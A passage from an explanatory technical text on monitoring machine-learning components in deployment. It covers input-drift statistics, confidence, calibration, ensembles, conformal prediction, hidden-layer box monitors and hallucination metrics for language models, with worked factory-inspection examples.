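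The choice of properties matters, since the team's monitor would have missed the blur if they had left out edges. *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection* (Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger, 2025) proposes a systematic process for choosing them. It reports that a monitor using the selected properties can improve safety by filtering out images that violate the ODD or that the model can't handle.

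Dim light and blur are examples of covariate shift, in which the form of the inputs changes but their content stays the same. In a semantic shift, the content is new, for example when an unfamiliar type of part appears on the conveyor. Simple image properties are poor at detecting this, because a well-lit new part can have ordinary brightness and plenty of edges. One alternative is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Other methods use the monitored model's layers or confidence.

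A model can label some OOD images correctly and fail on images that closely resemble its training data. Dario and colleagues distinguish the training distribution from the model scope, the set of inputs on which a given model is correct. Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that an OOD input need not violate any of the larger system's safety requirements, and they propose monitoring safety directly.

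### Sample size and repeated tests

The customary limits for the PSI are the same for any number of inputs. If the population hasn't changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of inputs approximately follows a chi-square distribution, so the PSI averages about (number of bins − 1) ÷ (number of inputs). With ten bins and 50 inputs, that average is already 0.18.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each case. With ten equal bins, 24% of the unchanged samples of 50 reached the limit of 0.25, but fewer than 1% of the samples of 100 did. With a moderate shift (a true index of 0.1), 55% of the samples of 50 reached the limit, but almost none of the samples of 500 did. If a bank uses the same limit for all its portfolios, a small portfolio is therefore much more likely than a large one to reach it after a moderate shift or no shift at all.

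Singh found an even stronger effect in a simulation of 30 days without drift, using a limit of 0.2. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150, on fewer than two with 200 and on none with 300. Singh used a single data set, so the figure of 200 records is a rough guide at best.

A significance test takes the number of inputs into account, but with many inputs it can report changes that are too small to matter. Suppose the camera station takes 10,000 photographs in a day, and the share of bright ones falls from 50% to 49% while the share of dark ones rises from 20% to 21%. The PSI is only 0.0007. Multiplying it by 10,000 gives about 7, which is above the chi-square limit of 6 for three bins at the 5% level, so the test reports a significant change. The photographs probably have become slightly darker, but not enough to require replacing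 the lamp.

Potgieter and colleagues therefore test instead whether the change is larger than the bank can tolerate. The bank first sets a limit, such as five percentage points in any bin, and the test raises an alarm only if the data show a larger change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) suggests reporting the overlap between the two distributions, which is easy to interpret, although somebody still has to decide how much overlap is enough. The overlap is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 80%, in the first brightness example and 99% in the second.

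More tests also produce more false alarms. Suppose a model has 100 input columns and software tests each one at the 1% level. If the columns are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm per batch is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is lower if columns rise and fall together, because their false alarms then tend to occur in the same batches.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each column at 0.01% brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 1% per batch. Real shifts then have to be larger to trigger an alarm. With 100 inputs in each set, the required KS gap rises from 0.23 to 0.31.

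Singh's results on this point are hard to interpret. Testing 14 columns at the 5% level should produce a false alarm on about half of the 30 days, but the KS test averaged fewer than one such day. The counts were also identical with and without the correction. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both cases.

Like control charts, these calculations assume that inputs are independent, which is often untrue of factory data. For such data, Jourdan proposes narrowing the reference set before the test, so that the software compares a batch with a more relevant part of the old data. This approach reliably detected changes in the operating conditions in a milling experiment.

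### When the correct answer changes

In concept drift, the relation between the inputs and the correct answers changes. The stricter quality standard for scratches described earlier is an example. In the notation of probability, the joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

Every metric on inputs depends only on the first factor, whereas concept drift changes the second.

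In a realistic example from credit scoring, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether customers in arrears will pay. If inflation or interest rates rise, the model's inputs, such as customers' ages and numbers of accounts, may stay the same while fewer customers can afford to pay. The stability index then stays low even though the predictions get worse.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reproduced the effect by gradually changing the relation between one survey answer and the outcome a classifier had to predict. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell substantially. For the two variables involved, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed far below its alarm limit, and the KS test found no significant difference at any step. Other variables triggered some alarms, but they had also done so before the change began,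 and the alarms did not become more frequent as it grew. Solozobov's card-payment experiment had the same result, so input metrics can miss such changes on more than one data set and with more than one statistic.

A change in how data are recorded can look like a change in the customers. In another example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a credit model treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender then checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, which adds one enquiry to each. The model now rates many customers as riskier, although their actual risk has not changed. As with the torn mesh and the drifted sensor at the pigment manufacturer, a drift metric would detect this change but not identify its cause.

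### Do drift alarms predict a loss of accuracy?

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes drift or data-quality metrics as weakly correlated with actual performance losses. Several recent experiments have measured how weak this correlation can be.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied models that classify rows of a table. They collected 14 data sets in which the inputs had changed, and counted half of the changes as harmful because accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. They set each monitor to raise a false alarm on 5% of unchanged batches and then ran it on the changed ones.

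A version of MMD raised an alarm on at least 68% of the batches for every harmful change, and on all or nearly all of them for five of the seven. It also raised an alarm on nearly every batch for five of the seven harmless changes, including one that increased accuracy by 9.4 points. The line between harmful and harmless is somewhat arbitrary, since two of the "harmless" changes lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, but moving it would not make the metric separate the two groups. Although an alarm from this monitor is good evidence that the inputs have changed, it is poor evidence that the model has got worse.

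Nguyen and colleagues also explain why a drift metric can change when accuracy does not. If the relation between inputs and answers is stable, accuracy changes only when inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but a drift metric responds to any shift in the inputs. For example, if the camera station switches from grey parts to blue ones and the model handles both equally well, the metric registers a change although accuracy stays the same. The team's own monitor, which briefly retrains part of the model, was better at distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones, but it also raised many alarms on several of the harmless changes.

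Small drift scores can be misleading too. Bishi and colleagues tested two general-purpose forecasting models on three sets of traffic data. In each set, they compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with quieter times, and one group of sensors with another. They measured the size of each shift with the KS statistic, the difference in means and the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two sets of equal size, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average gap between values of the same rank.

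In the largest data set, one model's error rose by 29% at weekends, although this shift had the smallest distance of the three (55 vehicles per 15 minutes). The shift from rush hours to quieter times had the largest distance (142), but the error fell by about a third. Over all nine comparisons, larger shifts tended to go with smaller losses. Nine cases are too few to establish a negative relation, but they suggest that a factory or road authority should not rank its problems by drift score.

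Part of the explanation is that these models subtract the average of the recent readings and divide by their standard deviation before forecasting, then reverse both steps afterwards. If every count rises by 100 vehicles, the forecast also rises by 100 and the error stays the same, while the Wasserstein distance grows by 100. This normalization cannot be the whole explanation, because removing level and scale from the data before measuring the distance did not improve the correlation.

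Other evidence is more favourable to drift metrics. *DriftGuard*, a 2026 study of supply-chain forecasting, found that forecast error rose from 0.048 to 0.126 under mild drift and to 0.217 under severe drift. Drift size may therefore be a useful guide to model error in some applications, but engineers have to test this for each model.

Drift metrics can also reveal changes that have little effect on measured accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined changes such as the arrival of COVID-19 in X-ray images and found that monitoring the model's performance alone was a poor way to detect them. A hospital might want to know that a new disease has appeared in its images even if the model's average score hasn't dropped.

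How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response to it. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) rebuilt a classifier after each alarm. Missed drifts were associated with lower accuracy, as expected, but accuracy could be high even with many false alarms. Frequent rebuilding may be acceptable where it is automatic and correct labels are plentiful. It is much less attractive at a factory that must pay inspectors to label new photographs and must then prove the station's capability again.

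When engineers know which conditions harm a model, they can monitor those conditions directly. For example, they can tell from the calendar when the weekend failure will occur, although three drift statistics gave no useful warning of it. Bishi and colleagues used past data to choose the best method for each type of day, which for weekends was a plain historical average. This reduced the average weekend error to 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes, from 26.1 with the worse of the two models.

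*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) applies the same idea to images. A martingale here is a running score that is not expected to grow while the inputs come from the usual source. The paper compares a martingale built for brightness alone with two general-purpose ones. When brightness shifted, the specialised monitor raised the first alarm 89% of the time. It raised none for the other two kinds of shift in the test, so a technician who saw its alarm would know to check the lighting. A factory would need other monitors to detect blur or an unfamiliar part.

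## Metrics on predictions and internal values

Engineers can build a brightness monitor only if they already know that dim light harms the model's predictions. Metrics on the model's predictions and internal values don't require engineers to know the harmful conditions in advance, because these metrics depend on how the model processed the input. The available metrics vary with the type of model. A classifier, like the one at the camera station, chooses a label. A detector finds objects in an image and draws a box around each. A regressor estimates a number, such as the thickness of a battery electrode.

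### Confidence scores

A neural-network classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(j) = exp(z(j)) ÷ Σ exp(z(k))

The model predicts the label with the highest probability. That probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is the usual confidence score. Suppose the camera station has three labels, and one photograph produces logits of 4 for "good", 2 for "scratched" and 1 for "cracked". The probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the model labels the part "good" with a confidence of 0.84.

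The energy score uses the logits without converting them into probabilities:

energy = T × ln Σ exp(z(k) ÷ T)

The temperature T is often set to 1, which gives an energy of 4.17 here. If all three logits were lower by 3, the probabilities would stay the same but the energy would fall to 1.17. The energy score therefore keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, in which a high value means high confidence. Other papers reverse the sign.

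Both scores can be high for an input that fits none of the labels, because a classifier learns only what separates the labels it was trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model trained to distinguish trucks from cars, which may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to match the features it uses for trucks. They tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs. At those thresholds, scores based on logits, including these two, also accepted more than 60% of the OOD photographs on average. Conversely, ordinary photographs that show several kinds of object tend to get low confidence, because more than one label would be right.

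Confidence is more useful for finding wrong labels on familiar kinds of input. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that no prevalent method outperformed a softmax baseline across a range of realistic sources of failure. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for medical images.

However, rounding can make different softmax scores identical. If the top logit exceeds all the others by 20 in one prediction and by 30 in another, 32-bit arithmetic rounds both probabilities to exactly 1, so the monitor can't rank the two predictions. *A Call to Reflect* recommends 64-bit arithmetic or a higher temperature to avoid this.

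### Calibration

A confidence of 0.84 is the probability of a correct label only if the model is calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 80% of the labels with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure the deviation from this ideal, engineers sort labelled test images into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of images in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

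Suppose that 80% of the images have a mean confidence of 0.95 and the model labels 90% of them correctly. The other 20% have a mean confidence of 0.7, and the model labels 60% of them correctly. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.06, and the model is overconfident in both bins.

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, and choose the T that makes confidence match accuracy on labelled images. A T above 1 lowers the confidence; with T = 2, the confidence of 0.84 in the earlier example becomes 0.63. The label stays the same because the order of the logits does not change.

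Older image models tended to be overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer ones such as ConvNeXt tend to be underconfident on familiar images. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.016, but it could worsen calibration on corrupted images. At the most severe level of corruption, it increased the ECE of a model called EVA by 0.034. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels a newer model's underconfidence. If temperature scaling has already corrected that underconfidence, corruption can leave the model overconfident.

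*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) also reports that calibration frequently fails when the form of the inputs changes. To find remedies, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers and tested them on real changes, such as new medical scanners and new locations, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* For single models, adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration data worked best. Better calibration after a shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images, so a factory may have to choose between them.

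A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does not help a monitor find errors. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and gives every label it predicts a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong labels.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble consists of several models that engineers train separately for the same task, for example from different random starting values. The system averages their predictions, and a monitor measures how much they disagree. For a classifier, the measure can be based on entropy, which for two labels is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when both are equally likely:

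disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The table shows two photographs for which four models give the same average prediction.

| Probability of "defective" from the four models | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the first row, all the models give uncertain predictions, perhaps because a shadow covers the part in the photograph. In the second, each model gives a confident prediction but the predictions differ, which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine how to label such a part. More training data could resolve the disagreement in the second row but probably not the uncertainty in the first.

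Ensembles are especially useful for regressors, which often produce a number without a confidence score. If five models estimate an electrode's thickness at 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 micrometres, the standard deviation is 1.6. If they estimate 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 15.8, so the estimate deserves less trust.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If every model learned from brightly lit photographs, all of them may miss the same faint crack. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that more data can make this worse, because models trained on plenty of familiar data agree more closely even on unfamiliar inputs. They showed this with an approximate method that represents many possible versions of a model's last layer. As they added training data, the method's ability to detect out-of-distribution images declined towards that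 of a single model.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles also improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images. Calibrating each model before averaging gave the best results. The main drawback is that five models need about five times as much computation as one. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several models by running one network repeatedly with different parts randomly switched off, but the repeated runs still take time.

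### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A simple version works as follows:

1. Engineers collect 99 labelled photographs that they did not use for training. For each, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.7.
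3. For each new photograph, the software outputs every label with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

A larger set of labels means more doubt. For example, a photograph with label probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 gets a set with one label. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the set contains two labels, and a monitor can send the part to a person.

The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but only as an average over all inputs. On a production line where 1% of the parts are cracked, sets that contained only the label "good" would be correct 99% of the time and miss every crack. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with one label. Suppose a station with two labels gives both of them for 500 parts and a single label for another 500. The first 500 sets are always correct because they contain every label, so 90% of all the sets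 can be correct even if 100 of the 500 single labels are wrong.

Another condition is exchangeability, which means roughly that the calibration photographs and the new ones would be statistically indistinguishable if shuffled together. An ageing lamp violates this condition, so the sets may contain the correct label less often than guaranteed. Some newer versions relax the condition. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues add that conformal sets do not directly reflect the accuracy of the underlying model.

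For a regressor, the simplest conformal method gives an interval around each estimate. If the 90th smallest error in the calibration data is 4 micrometres, the interval extends 4 micrometres on either side. Because its width is the same for every electrode, it can't be used to identify doubtful estimates. A monitor needs a version whose interval widens for difficult inputs.

### Checks on hidden-layer values

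A monitor can record the values in a network's hidden (intermediate) layers for the training images and flag a new image whose hidden values are unusual. One way to measure how unusual they are is the Mahalanobis distance, applied to the hidden values instead of to brightness and saturation. Engineers compute a separate mean for each label, and the monitor flags an image that is far from all of them.

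A box monitor is simpler, because it only checks whether each value lies within a recorded range. Suppose the layer has just two hidden values. Engineers build and use the monitor in five steps:

1. They run the training images through the model and keep the ones that it labels correctly. For the label "good", these produce the points (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3), (7, 8), (8, 7) and (9, 9).
2. They group neighbouring points. Here the first three form one group and the last three another.
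3. They draw the smallest box around each group. The first box runs from 1 to 2 on the first value and from 1 to 3 on the second. The other runs from 7 to 9 on both.
4. They do the same for every other label.
5. At run time, the monitor computes the point for each new photograph and looks up the boxes for the label that the model assigned. If the point is outside all of them, the monitor raises an alarm.

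A new photograph with the label "good" and the point (2, 2) passes, while one at (5, 5) triggers an alarm. Without the grouping in step 2, a single box would run from 1 to 9 on both values. The monitor would then accept (5, 5), although no training image produced a similar point.

Keeping only correctly labelled images in step 1 also helps. Suppose the model labelled a cracked training part "good", and its point was (6, 2). Including it would stretch the first box to 6, and the monitor would accept a new photograph at (5, 2). *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of leaving such images out. On average, the share of errors that a box monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, while about 68% of its alarms were correct either way. The gain is small, but leaving the images out takes almost no extra work.

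Dario and colleagues tested a box monitor on a detector that finds runways in images taken during landing. The detector made an error on about 20% of ordinary test images. The monitor rejected 10.6% of these images, and the detector was wrong on 38% of those rejected, so the monitor missed four-fifths of the errors. A check on brightness and other image properties rejected 19.1% of the images, but the detector was wrong on only 21% of those, so the check did little better than rejecting images at random.

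Metrics on hidden values can also miss new kinds of input. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the model to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two produced similar hidden values. A new type of metal part could likewise produce hidden values similar to those of an old one.

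Choosing the most informative hidden values improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, choosing them required examples of the OOD images, and values that worked well for one set of images worked worse for others.

### Consistency rules

Software can detect some errors by comparing predictions that should agree. If a detector finds a pedestrian in the first and third of three consecutive video frames but not in the second, it probably missed the pedestrian in the second. To apply this rule, software has to decide whether boxes in different frames show the same person. It usually computes their intersection over union, which is the area that both boxes cover divided by the total area they cover. If a box 100 pixels wide and 100 high moves 20 pixels sideways, the overlap is 8,000 pixels and the total is 12,000, which gives 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the software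 treats the two boxes as the same person.

The metric is the number of such contradictions per minute, and a high value means the detector is unstable. Other rules flag a label that flips between "car" and "truck", or a box whose size or position is implausible. For a regressor, a rule can limit how fast the output changes. If a model's estimate of an aircraft's position jumps by 200 metres in a tenth of a second, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong, because the aircraft would have to fly at 2,000 metres per second.

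Consistency rules can sometimes prove an error without any ground-truth labels, which a confidence score can't do. If a camera station photographs the same part twice and labels it first "good" and then "defective", one label is certainly wrong, though it is unclear which. In video, a broken rule is weaker evidence because a pedestrian who disappears between frames may have walked behind a parked van. The main weakness of these rules is that they miss consistent errors, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in every frame. Engineers also need to know each application well to write its rules.

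### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Researchers developed many of these metrics to detect OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should instead reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input is OOD. They define the model scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and an ideal monitor accepts these inputs and rejects all others. Retraining the model can change its scope even if the inputs stay the same.

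They argue that OOD has no clear boundary. When they brightened ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles by factors of 2, 3 and 4, their model's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Treating factor 2 as OOD would discard about four correct labels for every wrong one, while treating it as normal would accept all the additional errors.

They also argue that, even if everyone agreed on a boundary, a perfect OOD monitor would reject good predictions on unfamiliar inputs and let through errors on familiar ones.

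To measure how many errors get through, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three collections of ordinary images with nine kinds of OOD images. Three of the nine contained new kinds of object, three had changes such as blur, and three had adversarial attacks (small alterations designed to cause errors). With two networks, this gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejected every OOD image and accepted every ordinary one. The median share of errors it caught was below 93% when the OOD images showed new kinds of object, and lower still for the other two types.

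These figures depend heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a model labels 94% of ordinary images correctly and is always wrong on new objects. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 600 errors on the ordinary ones and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If the test has 10,000 ordinary images but only 100 of new objects, the same detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. On a production line where unfamiliar parts are rare, OOD detection could miss most errors.

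The team also compared six real monitors, and their ranking depended on the test. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD images. A factory that chose a monitor by its OOD score might therefore not get the best one for finding wrong labels.

Later work mostly supports this criticism. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) evaluates monitors by how well they detect errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting errors.

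Adding an OOD check to softmax confidence can still help. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that accept a prediction only if both its softmax confidence and a separate OOD score are high enough. It reports the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of familiar images that the system accepts and labels correctly. In one experiment with very different OOD images, the best second score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2. With OOD images similar to the training data, the largest improvement was from 67.4 to 67.7. Both results use the thresholds that worked best on the test images, so adding a second score could not have lowered F1. In another experiment, with thresholds fixed in advance on different OOD images, F1 rose from 24.4 to 26.0, while ideal thresholds would have given 31.9.

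Strong corruption is another reason to check the input. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the runway images, the detector made errors on 82% of them, but the box monitor caught errors on only 5%, probably because the noise disturbed the hidden values the monitor relied on. The check on image properties rejected every noisy image, including the 18% that the detector handled correctly. The study, which Guérin co-authored, recommends filtering out unsuitable inputs first and then checking the model's behaviour on the rest.

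*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives a different definition of model scope for a regressor, in which an input is in scope if the model's hidden values contain the meaningful features on which its estimates are known to rely. If those features are missing, the system should discard the estimate, even when the image looks normal and the estimate is confident. Software can check this definition at run time, unlike the original, which requires the correct answer. An estimate could still be wrong when all the features are present.

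### Estimating accuracy without labels

If confidence is calibrated, its average is an estimate of accuracy. Suppose a model labels four parts with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The expected number of correct labels is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 3, so the expected accuracy is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Four parts are too few to test this estimate, but over thousands of parts it should be close to the real accuracy as long as the calibration holds. If a new kind of glare lowers the real accuracy to 0.5 and the confidences stay the same, the estimate is still 0.75.

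Small calibration errors matter when failures are rare. In the lamp example, 5 of the 9,905 parts labelled "good" are cracked with the fresh lamp, and 40 of 9,940 with the aged one. The average confidence in the label "good" would have to fall from 99.95% to 99.60% to reveal this increase. A calibration error of one percentage point corresponds to about 99 parts, more than the increase of 35.

Average thresholded confidence estimates a model's accuracy without treating confidence as a probability. If a model is 90% accurate on labelled images, engineers find the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 90% of them, for example 0.62. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 on only 84% of a later batch, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

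A single threshold or temperature works poorly when some labels are much rarer than others, because models trained on such data tend to be overconfident about common labels and underconfident about rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore fit a separate value for each predicted label. Across three classification tasks, this reduced the average error of the thresholded estimate from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and to 2.9 when combined with temperature scaling. When the new images came only from the two rarest classes, the average error over several methods fell only from 27.0 to 21.7 points. A factory that suddenly receives many cracked parts would face a similar shift towards rare classes.

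*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting a model's accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 data sets. A method counted as effective on a data set if its ranking of the models had a correlation above 0.7 with their real accuracy. Nine methods were effective on one set of artificially corrupted images, but none was effective on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. On three data sets that tested the subgroup where models do worst, at most one method was effective.

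One of these sets consists of portraits of blond men. Most blond people in the training data were women, so models learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently labelled the men "not blond". Confidence can't reveal this kind of error. However, the study measures how well a method ranks different models, and an engineer monitoring one model over time needs a somewhat different ability.

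Importance weighting estimates accuracy from labelled reference data instead of confidence. Suppose the camera station's model is 99% accurate on bright photographs, 97% on medium ones and 90% on dark ones. If the shares of these photographs change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%, as in the earlier brightness example, the estimated accuracy falls from 96.6% to 94.8%. This works only if the accuracy within each group stays the same. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, methods of this kind commonly assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed. They would miss the effect of a stricter standard for scratches.

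Engineers can also train a second model to predict the errors of the first. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks the share of large predicted errors over time and raises an alarm when that share becomes too high. The second model can also fail after a shift, and without labels engineers cannot determine how reliable the alarms are.

### Late and selective labels

Correct answers that arrive late may give a misleading picture of accuracy. If customers return broken parts after six weeks, the factory learns how accurate the station was six weeks ago. The first returns are also unrepresentative, because parts with large cracks tend to break sooner. An engineer who assumes the station was right about every part without a complaint will overestimate accuracy at first and have to lower the figure later.

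A more persistent problem is selective labels, where the component's decisions determine which correct answers become known. Suppose the camera station receives 9,900 sound parts and 100 cracked ones. It rejects 60 of the cracked parts and 200 of the sound ones, and the factory scraps all 260 without checking them. Customers eventually discover the 40 cracked parts among the 9,740 that passed, so the station appears to be 99.6% accurate. Counting the 200 false rejects would lower that figure to 97.6%.

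This measurement can improve as the station gets worse. If the station starts rejecting every slightly doubtful part, fewer cracked parts reach customers and the apparent accuracy rises, but the factory scraps more sound parts. Retraining on the parts that passed would make the problem worse, because the new data would include none of the sound parts that the station wrongly rejected.

The factory can correct this by checking a random sample of rejects before scrapping them. If an inspector examines 26 of the 260 and finds 20 sound parts, each represents ten, so the estimate is 200 false rejects. This takes far less work than searching for missed cracks among the thousands of parts that passed. To estimate the number of missed cracks, the inspector can examine all the passed parts with low confidence and a random 1% of the rest, counting each crack found in the 1% sample as 100. The random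 sample is necessary because some cracked parts will have passed with high confidence.

Selective labels are harder to correct in lending than in manufacturing. An inspector can still check a scrapped part for cracks, but nobody can observe whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it. A bank could approve a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse, but it would have to accept the losses on those who default.

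## Metrics on generated text and agent actions

Software can compare a label or a number directly with the correct one, but text is harder to check. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many different sequences of tokens can express the same correct answer. A false sentence can also be as fluent as a true one.

Researchers call fluent text that is false or unsupported a hallucination. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions two examples. A report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government cited works that do not exist and included an invented court quotation, and Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Checks on format, length or spelling would not catch such errors.

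### Token probabilities

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually partly at random. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln p(i))

Here p(i) is the probability of token i and N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is 1 if every token has a probability of 1, and higher values mean greater uncertainty.

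| Answer | Probability of the whole answer | Perplexity | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens: 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.13 | 1.67 | 0.2 |
| 20 tokens, all 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 20 tokens, 19 at 0.99 and one at 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.09 | 0.2 |

The last answer has the lowest perplexity even though one of its tokens has a low probability. If that token is a year or a dose, the correctness of the whole answer depends on it. A monitor can therefore also use the lowest token probability, one of the metrics in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026).

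A model's uncertainty is often concentrated in a few tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in a typical output from a Qwen model, the entropy of the token probabilities was near zero at most steps and rose sharply at a few. The study also examined wrong answers from nine Qwen and Llama models. In 16% to 47% of these answers, depending on the model, the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at the step where the model settled on a wrong one. In the other cases, the probabilities gave little indication of the correct answer.

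Low entropy is not evidence that an output is true. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can produce nonsense with low entropy, and that a refusal such as "I don't know" has the same low entropy as a confident correct answer. On questions that asked for citations, wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones.

When a provider doesn't release token probabilities, engineers can run the finished text through a second, open model and use its probabilities instead. However, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these probabilities reflect the second model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from the first model's.

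### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, separated the two by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Their method has three steps:

1. Software asks the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can differ.
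2. Another language model compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Software computes the entropy over the groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

The software estimates P(c), the probability of group c, from the token probabilities of the answers in that group. If token probabilities are unavailable, it uses the group's share of the answers, which worked about as well.

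For example, a technician asks a maintenance assistant how tightly to fasten a camera bracket, and software samples ten answers:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 newton metres | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 20 newton metres | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 30 newton metres | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

If all ten answers meant 25 newton metres, the semantic entropy would be 0. Without the grouping, ten different wordings of that answer would give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the semantic entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 in the example.

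Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten samples per question. They measured its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50%. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy without grouping.

The grouping can separate answers that agree. The team asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service, and some answers gave the full date while others gave only the year. The software put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. Long texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. The team had a model split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim would answer, then computed the semantic entropy for those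 questions.

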